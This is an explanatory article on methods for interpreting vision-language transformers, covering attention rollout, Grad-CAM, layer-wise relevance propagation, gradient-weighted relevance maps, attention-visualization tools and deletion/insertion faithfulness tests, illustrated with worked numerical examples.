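# Gradient and visualization methods versus probing tasks for explaining vision-language transformers

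## What is there to explain in a vision-language transformer?

A vision-language transformer is a neural network that takes an image and a piece of text and processes them together. People use these models to answer questions about images, write captions and find the image that fits a sentence. The model computes each answer through many arithmetic operations on learned numbers, and the answer alone doesn't show which words or parts of the image it depended on. Researchers have two main ways of finding out more. Gradient and visualization methods trace a particular prediction back to words and parts of the image, or display how these interact inside the model. Probing tasks test whether a chosen part of the model holds information about a chosen property, such as the number of objects in an image.

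### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose a model receives a photograph containing a bed and a door, and the question "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" The correct answer is "right". The question comes from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses it and some 5,500 others to study how generative models combine images and text.

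The model first turns both inputs into tokens, which are vectors of equal length that the transformer operates on. For the question, the model splits the text into words or pieces of words and looks up a learned vector for each. For the photograph, an image encoder cuts the picture into square patches of fixed size and computes a vector for each. Older models used an object detector instead. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) kept 36 detected objects per image and made one token from each, so the door could be a single token, whereas a patch-based model spreads it over many. Attention doesn't depend on order or position, so the model also needs the position of each word in the sentence and of each patch or object in the picture.

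The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on every token separately. The form of attention now in general use comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. For every token *i*, the module multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j*, and converts the results into attention weights:

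$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the comparisons from growing so large that training stalls. Token *i* then receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, so the query and key determine how much of token *j*'s value reaches token *i*. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1. If the word "door" had only three patches to draw on, with scaled comparisons of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

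A layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. VisualBERT, an early model (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019), has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for one photograph and one question.

No layer overwrites what came before it. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, who leave out a rescaling step called layer normalization, the vector of token *i* after layer ℓ is

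$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention module and $f_i^{\ell}$ that of the feed-forward network. The running vector to which every layer adds its output is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can split the final vector into the contributions of single layers and single heads, a technique that *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* covers under the name of representation decomposition. Any part of the model that one can examine alone in this way, whether a layer, a head or the vector at one token, is a component.

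At the end, the model has to turn vectors into an answer. Many models of 2019 did this with an extra token among the text tokens, written [CLS] for "classification". It stands for no word, and its starting vector is the same for every photograph and question, so anything its final vector holds about this bed and this door has arrived through attention. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) used the final [CLS] vector as the joint representation of image and text, and trained it by having the model judge whether a sentence and a picture belonged together. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) multiplied the final [CLS] vector, number by number, with the vector of a similar token for the whole image, and a small classifier then chose among 3,129 possible answers.

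To write an answer, a generative model uses the final vector at the last position of the input to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. In the simplest case, it outputs the most probable word. In practice, explaining the answer "right" therefore means explaining one number, either the probability of "right" as the next word or, in the older design, its score in a fixed list of answers.

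### Three architectures

Vision-language transformers differ in where they combine image and text. Single-stream models such as VisualBERT and UNITER put image regions and words into one sequence and process them with the same layers, so each word's representation can include image information from the first layer on. To test how much this early mixing matters, Li and colleagues built a version of VisualBERT that combined image and text only in an added final layer. Accuracy on VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, fell modestly, from 70.8 to 68.2 percent, but the two versions performed about equally at matching phrases to image regions.

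Two-stream models process each modality separately before combining them. LXMERT has nine layers for words only, five for image objects only, and then five cross-modality layers. In each cross-modality layer, words attend to objects and objects attend to words (cross-attention), and then each modality attends to itself (self-attention). ViLBERT achieves much the same result by sending each stream's keys and values to the other stream's attention module in selected layers. Lu and colleagues gave the text many more layers of its own before this exchange because they reasoned that features from an object detector have already gone through a deep network.

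The generative models in wide use today start from a language model and feed it image tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model made of an image encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The connecting network merges each two-by-two square of visual features into one token. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with the same three parts, which compresses the 1,024 tokens that its encoder produces for each large tile of an image into 256. Most of its parameters are in the language model, which has 235 billion in the largest version, compared with 5.5 billion for vision.

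The encoder has its own attention layers, so by the time the token for a piece of the door reaches the language model, it may already hold information from elsewhere in the image. Merging features also limits how precisely a score for each token can pick out a place in the image. Qwen3-VL also takes visual features from three levels of its encoder and adds them to the residual stream in the first three layers of the language model, so a method that looks only at the input tokens will miss some of the visual information.

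### The four blocks of the attention matrix

The attention weights of one head form a square table with a row for each query token and a column for each key token. When the input contains both image and text, the table has four blocks. Two represent intra-modality interaction, where words attend to words or patches attend to patches. The other two represent inter-modality (cross-modal) interaction, where words attend to patches or patches attend to words.

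The blocks differ greatly in size. The question about the door has 14 tokens if each word and the question mark count as one token each. With 256 image tokens, the text block holds 196 weights, the image block 65,536, and each cross-modal block 3,584. The cross-modal blocks, which relate the picture to the question, make up less than a tenth of the table.

Papers name the cross-modal blocks in opposite ways. Tan and Bansal describe attention as "from language to vision" when the queries come from words and the keys from the image. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an interactive tool for displaying attention, uses "language-to-vision" for the block with image queries and text keys, although the paper's one-line description of the block gives the opposite direction from the calculation that follows it. Other researchers name the direction in which information travels, from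 key to query. Zhang and colleagues write of flow from image to question, and *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) uses "Image → Question" for the route by which visual evidence enters the question tokens. Specifying which modality supplies the queries and which supplies the keys avoids the ambiguity, as does the phrase "words attending to patches", which puts the query first.

| | Words attending to patches (text query, image key) | Patches attending to words (image query, text key) |
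|---|---|---|
| Tan and Bansal | language to vision | vision to language |
| Aflalo and colleagues | vision-to-language | language-to-vision |
| Lu and colleagues | language-conditioned image attention | image-conditioned language attention |
| Zhang and colleagues | image to question | none, since the image comes first |

The last cell reflects a difference between architectures. A generative language model applies a mask that prevents each token from attending to later tokens. In the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, the photograph precedes the question, so patches cannot attend to the words and one of the two cross-modal blocks contains only zeros. The representation of the door at its own patches is therefore the same whatever the user asks, whereas in VisualBERT or LXMERT the question can change it.

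Attention weights also mean different things in different designs. In a single-stream model, each word's weights are spread over both words and image patches and add up to 1, so more weight on the image leaves less for the text. In LXMERT's cross-attention, a word's weights over the image objects add up to 1 on their own, even if the word has nothing to do with the picture. The total weight on the image is therefore not comparable between the two designs.

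### Two families of explanation

*Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (Vatsa, Jain and Singh, 2024), a survey of bias, robustness and interpretability, sorts the methods for explaining these models into two groups. According to the survey, gradient-based and visualization-based methods usually draw on interactions within and between the modalities to explain a decision visually. A typical result is a relevance map, a heat map over the image and the words that combines attention weights with gradients. The survey describes probing tasks as designed to explain "a particular aspect or component" of a model, and adds that they "can be restrictive". Usually, a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from the model's internal vectors.

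The methods in the survey's first group vary more than its name suggests. A relevance map explains one prediction. VL-InterpreT, which Vatsa and colleagues place in the same group, displays attention weights and internal vectors without tying them to any outcome. A user picks a head and a word, and the tool colours the image by the weights from that word to each patch. The picture shows how one component behaves on one example, and it uses no gradient. The classification therefore separates methods partly by what they produce (a picture or a test score) and partly by what they explain (a decision or a property).

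In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications on attention-based multimodal models and found that attention-based techniques of this kind were the most common type of explanation. They also found that these techniques often miss part of the interaction between modalities, and that most work had focused on self-attention, with little on cross-attention or the residual connections between layers. Vatsa and colleagues, who reviewed only vision-language work, judged that most explanation methods there rely on probing tasks. The two reviews cover different sets of papers and classify them differently, so their findings need not conflict.

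### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks why the model answered "right" may want to know any of three things.

An explanation can identify which inputs mattered when the model answered one question about one photograph. It takes the form of a list of scores, called an attribution, with one score for each token, such as a patch that shows the door or the word "left". A model can do well on such questions with little help from the picture. Tan and Bansal report that a baseline given only the question got 41.1 percent of GQA answers right, compared with 60.3 percent for LXMERT with the image. On yes-or-no questions, the baseline reached 61.9 percent. A model that correctly answers "right" has therefore given only weak evidence that it used the patches showing the door.

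Finding out what a component of the model encodes requires many examples. A researcher could, for example, collect pictures with doors to the left and to the right of beds, take the vector at the word "door" after the eighth layer, and test whether a probe can tell the two cases apart. If it can, whether the door is to the left or right of the bed is decodable from that vector. This result applies to the component over the whole set of examples and does not explain the model's answer to any one of them.

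To find out which information a model uses, researchers intervene in its computation and observe the result. This is necessary because a vector can contain information that has no effect on the output, and a patch can affect the output by a route that no attribution score reveals. Zhang and colleagues blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the LLaVA models they tested, the lower layers carried general information about the whole image into the question tokens, the middle layers carried information about the objects in question, and the higher layers passed the combined result to the last position, where the answer appears. In the bedroom photograph, the door would therefore influence the answer "right" largely in the middle layers, at the question tokens.

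## How do attention and gradients become a heat map?

A heat map for the question about the door scores every word and patch and colours each one by its score. The simplest methods take the scores directly from the attention weights. Later methods also use more layers, other parts of the model, and the particular answer the researcher wants to explain.

### Raw attention from one head

For the simplest map, a researcher picks a layer, a head and a token, such as [CLS] or "door", and takes that token's attention weights on the image patches. Every method turns its scores into a picture in much the same way. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, arrange the scores in the patch grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. Each patch has only one score, so the heat map's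 soft edges come from this blending.

Raw attention becomes hard to interpret above the first layers because each token already contains information from others. If "door" took in information from a patch in layer 3, a head in layer 9 that attends to "door" also draws on that patch, even with no weight on the patch itself. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this effect in a small six-layer text model trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared this ranking of the words with the ranking by attention from [CLS]. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, near 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.69 in the first layer,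 −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

### Attention rollout across layers

In the same paper, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights through all the layers. The method averages each layer's weights over the heads to obtain one matrix $W^{\ell}$ for layer ℓ. Because the residual stream also carries each token's old vector forward, it then mixes in the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

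$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = 0.5\,W^{\ell} + 0.5\,I$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer *L* down to the first gives the rollout:

$$\hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

The product sums the contributions of all the routes by which information from one token could have reached another. Suppose [CLS] gives "door" a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and "door" gives a patch a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. After both weights are halved, this route adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the patch's score. In the verb experiment, the correlation between rollout and the effect of replacing words reached 0.71 in the last layer.

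Rollout assumes an equal split between old vector and new information, and it ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how information propagates through attention, not of exactly how the internal vectors change. The verb result doesn't carry over to every model. In a sentiment-classification language model, Abnar and Zuidema found that neither raw attention nor rollout correlated above 0.13 with importance scores from gradients. They also tried a variant, attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. It agreed somewhat better with the replacement test in the middle layers, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is too slow for long inputs.

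Rollout also produces the same map whether the answer being explained is "right" or "left", because its calculation doesn't use the output. Chefer and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that it can't separate tokens that support an answer from tokens that count against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses rollout on an image transformer because rollout stays close to the matrices that route information to [CLS].

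### Grad-CAM and the choice of an answer

Gradients make the map specific to an answer. The gradient of the score for "right" with respect to a number inside the model is how fast the score would change if that number increased slightly. A positive gradient on an attention weight means slightly more attention there would raise the score. The same weight can have a negative gradient for "left".

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind for convolutional networks, the image models that preceded transformers. It uses the gradients of a chosen output, such as "dog", at the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the image regions that matter for it. A transformer has no such layer. Its final vectors are a poor substitute, because a classifier that reads only [CLS] has zero gradients at every other token. Chefer and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM to the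 [CLS] row of the last attention layer and treated each head as one channel of an image feature. If $g_h$ is the average gradient over the weights that head *h* gives to the patches, the score of patch *j* is

$$m_j = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h\, A^{h}_{\text{[CLS]},j}\right)$$

where *H* is the number of heads. Each head gets a single factor for the whole image. A head whose gradient is strongly positive at the door and equally negative elsewhere may therefore drop out of the map altogether.

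In the 2020 comparison, Grad-CAM was the only older method whose map changed with the chosen class on photographs with two kinds of object, although Chefer and colleagues found the maps unconvincing. Researchers still use Grad-CAM on recent models. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) computed Grad-CAM maps over all the language-model layers of models from the Qwen, Kimi and InternVL families, and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped with the objects the model had to count.

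### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Attention is only part of each layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the chosen answer and divides it up backwards through every operation until it reaches the input. Its central principle is conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer adds up to the same total. For an ordinary linear step, in which unit *j* receives the sum $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}x_i$, the basic rule gives input *i*

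$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

with a small ε to prevent division by zero. If two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to a unit with relevance 0.9, they receive 1.2 and −0.3. LRP can therefore represent evidence against an answer.

Conservation alone doesn't guarantee sensible scores. When the residual stream adds 100 and −99 to give 1, the rule assigns them relevances of 100 and −99, which have the correct sum but are far larger than the other scores. Attention is also a problem because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Chefer and colleagues proved that the usual rule for such products doesn't conserve relevance in general, and rescaled the results to restore the total.

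Researchers extended LRP to transformers in stages. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank attention heads and stopped before reaching the input, so it produced no heat map. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main sources of unreliable explanations and gave them more stable rules. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for the softmax, the step that turns comparisons between queries and keys into attention weights. If $x_i$ is the comparison with key *i*, $s_i$ the resulting weight and $R'_i$ the relevance that has reached this weight, then

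$$R_i = x_i\left(R'_i - s_i\sum_j R'_j\right)$$

The bracket is zero when a weight has its proportional share of the relevance, so a comparison receives positive or negative relevance only to the extent that the weight's share differs from this. Some relevance goes to a constant term that belongs to no input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the softmax still outputs equal positive weights when every comparison is zero.

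AttnLRP takes about as long as one ordinary gradient calculation and can score units in any layer, including the feed-forward networks. Its developers tested it on language models and image transformers and found it more faithful to the model's behaviour than the alternatives. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the developers of the 2020 method, called AttnLRP the state of the art but found that all existing versions of LRP ignored the relevance that belongs to a token's position, as opposed to its content. Adding rules for position improved results on language and image models, and in certain cases position scores alone did better than standard methods. The paper did not test models that combine images and text, but ignoring position could matter there, because an answer of "right" or "left" depends on where the door and the bed are.

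### The relevance maps of Chefer, Gur and Wolf

Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method combined LRP with gradients and then multiplied the results across layers, as rollout does. It covered only self-attention, so it had no rule for the cross-attention layers of LXMERT or ViLBERT. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) added a rule for cross-attention and removed LRP. The newer method needs only the attention weights and their gradients, which a programmer can record without rewriting the model's layers.

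The method keeps a running matrix *R*, in which row *a*, column *b* holds the relevance of token *b* to the current content of token *a*. Before the first layer each token contains only itself, so the maps within each modality start as identity matrices:

$$R^{tt} = I, \qquad R^{ii} = I$$

Here *t* stands for text and *i* for image. No word has yet received anything from a patch, or a patch from a word, so the cross-modal maps start at zero:

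$$R^{ti} = 0, \qquad R^{it} = 0$$

Each layer then needs a single matrix that summarizes its heads. If $y$ is the score of the answer and $A^h$ the attention matrix of head *h*, the method multiplies every weight by its own gradient, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h}\odot A^h\right)$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives a linear estimate of how much the score would drop if that weight were set to zero. Unlike Grad-CAM, this method keeps a separate gradient for every pair of tokens.

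In self-attention, each token keeps its old content and adds a weighted mixture of what the other tokens contain. Its row of *R* should therefore keep its old entries and add the rows of the tokens it attended to, weighted by $\bar{A}$:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

This rule is enough for a single-stream model such as VisualBERT, because one matrix covers all the words and patches. The [CLS] row of the final matrix provides the heat map. The rule can also be written as $(I + \bar{A})R$, so it multiplies across layers as rollout does. Unlike rollout, it uses gradients and omits the equal split.

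Take an input with three tokens, [CLS], one word and one patch, in that order. Suppose the first layer gives

$$\bar{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

[CLS] attends to itself and the word, and the word attends mainly to the patch. Since *R* starts as the identity, it becomes

$$R_1 = I + \bar{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.1 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

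In the second layer, let the [CLS] row of $\bar{A}_2$ be (0.1, 0.5, 0) and all other entries zero. The new [CLS] row is its old row plus 0.1 times itself plus 0.5 times the word's row:

$$(1.2,\ 0.2,\ 0) + 0.1\,(1.2,\ 0.2,\ 0) + 0.5\,(0,\ 1.1,\ 0.4) = (1.32,\ 0.77,\ 0.20)$$

The patch ends with a relevance of 0.20, although [CLS] never attended to it directly. All of that relevance came through the word (0.5 × 0.4). A map of the raw [CLS] attention weights in either layer would have left the patch blank.

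### Rules for cross-attention

LXMERT processes words and image objects in separate streams, so the method updates four maps. When words attend to words, the text map follows the rule above. The words may also carry information from the image, which self-attention passes around among them:

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}R^{ti}$$

When words attend to image tokens, $\bar{A}$ has a row for each word and a column for each image token. The updates are

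$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top}\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}R^{it}$$

The second of these covers text information that returns to the text through the image. If the object "door" has already attended to the word "left", a word that then attends to the door also receives information from "left". Exchanging *t* and *i* gives the rules for image tokens attending to words.

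The bars on $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ indicate a normalization. Multiplying by gradients usually makes $\bar{A}$ small, so what a token has gathered from others looks tiny beside the 1 it started with. Chefer and colleagues wanted to give the two equal weight. They subtract the identity, divide each row by its sum, and add the identity back:

$$\hat{R} = R - I, \qquad \bar{R}_{mn} = \frac{\hat{R}_{mn}}{\sum_k \hat{R}_{mk}} + I_{mn}$$

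This choice can considerably change the balance between text and image. Suppose the numbers from the example occur in a two-stream model, with one layer inside each modality, then cross-attention from the word to the patch with weight 0.4, then self-attention in the text with [CLS] row (0.1, 0.5). The text scores are again 1.32 and 0.77. The normalization raises the self-relevance of both the word and the patch from 1.1 to 2, so the word's score for the patch is 2 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.6. [CLS] weights the word by 0.5, so the patch ends with 0.80 instead of 0.20. Without the normalization, it would end with about 0.24. Comparing the total relevance of the image with that of the text is therefore of little use across architectures, even where the ranking within each modality is informative.

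The transpose in the first cross-attention rule also makes the method depart from simple route-counting. If other words drew on a token earlier, the rule gives that token credit for the image information those words later receive. For example, if a word attends to [CLS] and then to an image patch, [CLS] immediately receives relevance from the patch, even though nothing has yet travelled from the patch to [CLS].

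### Results on VisualBERT and LXMERT

In 2021, Chefer and colleagues tested the maps with 10,000 questions from the VQA dataset on VisualBERT and LXMERT, two models now mainly of historical interest. They removed words or image tokens step by step, starting with the highest score, and recorded the model's accuracy. They then repeated the test starting with the lowest score. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly in the first test and slowly in the second. The figures for LXMERT are areas under the accuracy curve, in percent.

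| Method | Image, highest first (lower is better) | Image, lowest first (higher is better) | Text, highest first (lower is better) | Text, lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance maps (2021) | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| LRP with gradients (2020) | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| LRP on the last layer only | 52.82 | 60.90 | 24.22 | 45.15 |
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
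| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 34.14 | 37.99 |
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |

The new maps scored best in all four columns, but their lead over the 2020 method was small, and on text it was negligible. Rollout tended to rank the words backwards, since accuracy stayed higher when its most relevant words were removed first than when its least relevant words were. The image columns span a narrower range than the text columns, in part because LXMERT can answer many questions without the picture. On VisualBERT, the new maps also beat the other methods overall and were close to the 2020 method, with a clear lead in the text test. LRP added no measurable benefit here, which was the argument for leaving it out.

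Chefer and colleagues also changed their rules to test which parts matter. When they kept only the newest term in each update instead of adding it to the old matrix, LXMERT's two image tests gave 60.40 and 60.41, so the order of removal made almost no difference. Replacing the first cross-attention rule with a plain addition of $\bar{A}$ made one image score slightly worse and the other slightly better. The same change did more harm in DETR, an object-detection model, where average precision at outlining objects fell from 13.1 to 11.5. Chefer and colleagues suggest that LXMERT's 36 preselected regions leave less for these terms to correct. A model that divides the image into hundreds of patches doesn't preselect regions in this way.

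Because negative products are set to zero, a patch that pushes the model away from "right" gets the same score as a patch that has no effect. Achtibat and colleagues object to this and add that methods of this type produce checkerboard patterns in image maps and explain only the attention part of the model.

### VL-InterpreT and the display of single heads

A relevance map also merges all heads and layers into one picture, whereas VL-InterpreT, an interactive tool by Aflalo and colleagues, keeps them separate. It runs a model on a set of examples, 100 in the original study, and stores the attention weights and the vector of every token after each layer. The user can examine one head at a time in four views, one for each block of the attention matrix, starting from either a word or a patch.

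The head summary helps a user choose which of the many heads and layers to inspect. It is a grid with a cell for each head in each layer, coloured by a statistic such as the average attention between the modalities. In KD-VLP, the model under study, the grid highlighted head 8 in layer 11. For a film scene of a girl running towards a couple in a garden, the word "plants" attended to the plants in this head, and the token for the girl attended to the girl.

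Users can also add their own statistics. Aflalo and colleagues used a separate model to outline the people in each image, then computed the rank correlation between each outline and the attention from the matching person token to the image patches. The average correlation was above 0.5 in the middle and late layers and below 0.1 in the early ones, and it was especially high for head 9 in layer 8. So in this model, attention from words for people matches the right part of the picture only after several layers. The correlation doesn't show whether the model uses this match when it answers.

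A third display plots the tokens' internal vectors. The tool drops function words and background patches, then reduces each remaining vector from 768 numbers to two with t-SNE, a technique designed to keep similar vectors close together. For the word "plants" in layer 11, the nearest patch in the whole set of examples came from a different photograph and also showed plants. The tool fits a separate plot for each layer, so a token's neighbours within a plot are meaningful, but a change in its position between plots is not meaningful in itself.

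Aflalo and colleagues also use the maps to suggest why a model failed. When asked about the colour of someone's attire, KD-VLP answered "white" although the dress was maroon, and the attention map highlighted white feathers. Covering the feathers could test whether they caused the error, which is plausible. For newer models, *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts the output of any layer from 16 base models and their variants for whatever analysis the user chooses.

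### Models that write their answers

When a generative model answers, for example, "The door is to the right of the bed", it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Each prediction has its own score, so the researcher has to restart the relevance calculation for each token and read that token's row of *R* instead of the [CLS] row. If the attention mask keeps patches from attending to the words after them, the entries of *R* that record how relevant those words are to the patches stay at zero through all the layers.

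The mask distorts rollout as well. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in such models rollout would favour the earliest tokens, which every later token can attend to, and recommended a correction. *AtMan* (2023) reports that rollout on generative models produced strong artefacts at the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask. In a test of how well the maps located objects, rollout reached an average precision of 43.6, compared with 65.5 for AtMan's method, which alters attention weights and measures the change in the output.

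Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) adapted the 2021 relevance maps to LLaVA, a generative model. Their tool, *LVLM-Interpret*, draws a map for each generated token alongside the raw attention. When they asked LLaVA about the door of a garbage truck in one photograph, it answered that the door was open or closed depending on the wording of the question. Relevance was higher for the text than for the image in both answers. When they asked about the colour of a man's shirt, relevance was higher for the image, and editing the shirt to purple or green changed the answer to match. The second case is convincing because the edits show directly that the answer followed the picture. Two cases are too few to establish how often a high text score goes with an answer that ignores the image.

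The tool's third display searches for a small set of image patches that would change a word in the answer if masked. For the word "yellow" in an answer about the shirt, it takes the 50 image tokens with the most attention, infers a dependency graph from the last layer's attention weights, and searches outwards from "yellow". The graph is based only on attention, so the selected patches are candidates until someone masks them and reruns the model to check whether the word changes.

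Separate maps for each token become unwieldy when the answer is several sentences long, and averaging them gives "the" as much influence as "door". Studies that classify attention heads by static patterns have a related weakness. *ACT Now* (2026) criticizes them for missing how attention shifts as the answer grows, and separates heads that stay on the same image regions from heads that move to new ones.

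Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, built a method that produces one map for a whole answer. It begins with the same positive product of gradient and attention, but gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. It then scales each layer's matrix $E_\ell$ by a factor $\alpha_\ell$, which grows with the size of the layer's gradients and with its depth, and updates

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)R$$

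Finally, GLIMPSE averages the image maps of the generated tokens, giving more weight to tokens that the model predicted with high probability and that are highly relevant to the words of the prompt. When a model listed noodles among dishes that contained none, the word had a low probability and contributed little to the combined map. Finding the source of that mistake therefore requires the separate map for "noodles", which GLIMPSE also provides.

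Shen tested GLIMPSE on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and compared the maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.250. The 2021 relevance maps scored −0.153 with all the layers and 0.171 with only the last twelve, and rollout scored about zero. Without its preference for deep layers, GLIMPSE fell to −0.167. Rules that worked on LXMERT thus fail in a much deeper model unless they exclude the early layers or give them less weight. Shen acknowledges that agreement with people is an imperfect standard. In one case people looked at a tennis player while the map highlighted the clay and the lines, and the model correctly named a clay court. Deleting patches in order of their GLIMPSE scores reduced the model's confidence faster than using the other methods' scores, and nearly as fast as deleting the areas people had looked at.

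The weighting that makes the map usable also limits what it can trace. The factors $\alpha_\ell$ add up to 1 over all layers, so under this update rule all two-step routes together receive at most a quarter of the weight of the direct ones. This matters for models like the LLaVA models Zhang and colleagues studied, where information about objects reaches the answer through the question tokens. A map restricted to the last twelve layers has a similar problem, because it starts after much of this transfer may have happened and so attributes information from the image to the question tokens.

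## Do the heat maps show what the model relied on?

A heat map of the bedroom photograph can look convincing because it highlights the door, even if the model answered "right" from the wording of the question alone. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model relied on, whether or not it looks plausible to people. Nobody has a list of the patches a model used, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input and measuring what happens to the output.

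### Deletion and insertion tests

The usual test removes tokens in the order of their scores. Chefer and colleagues ran it on VisualBERT and LXMERT and counted how many questions each model still answered correctly. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

The model answers the question once, and the researchers keep this response fixed. An attribution method then scores the image patches, or the patches and the question words together. The researchers sort these tokens by score and split them into 20 groups of about equal size. In the deletion test, they remove the groups one at a time, starting with the highest scores, and compute the probability of the fixed response after each removal. To remove a patch, they replace that part of the photograph with a blurred copy and run the image encoder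 again. To remove a word, they replace it with a padding token, which carries no content. The insertion test starts with all groups removed and restores them in the same order.

The measured quantity is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's *n* tokens:

$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here *X* is the altered input and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token *t*. Yuan and colleagues rescale the result so that the original input gives 1 and the fully altered input gives 0, then calculate the area under the curve. A good ranking has a small area in the deletion test and a large one in the insertion test.

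Suppose the model gives "right" a probability of 0.80 with the full photograph and 0.40 with a completely blurred one, and the patches are divided into four groups. If blurring the groups in order of score lowers the probability to 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, the rescaled values are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.34. A worse ranking might lower the probability to 0.75, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, giving an area of 0.66.

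### What the tests can miss

Removing tokens creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with sharp patches next to blurred ones may confuse the model whatever the blurred patches showed, so the output can fall even if the model didn't rely on them. Each removal method makes the input unnatural in a different way, so Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, averaged their results over three: cutting the token out, blocking all attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token (for an image region, a vector of zeros). They still list the altered inputs as a limitation.

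Rescaling hides how much the picture affected the answer. If blurring the whole photograph lowered the probability of "right" only from 0.80 to 0.78, the rescaled curve would still run from 1 to 0, and a ranking could get the same area as before. Yuan and colleagues also don't let the deletion curve rise after it has fallen. When removing a patch makes the response more probable, the curve stays flat, so a patch that counts against the answer looks like one that has no effect.

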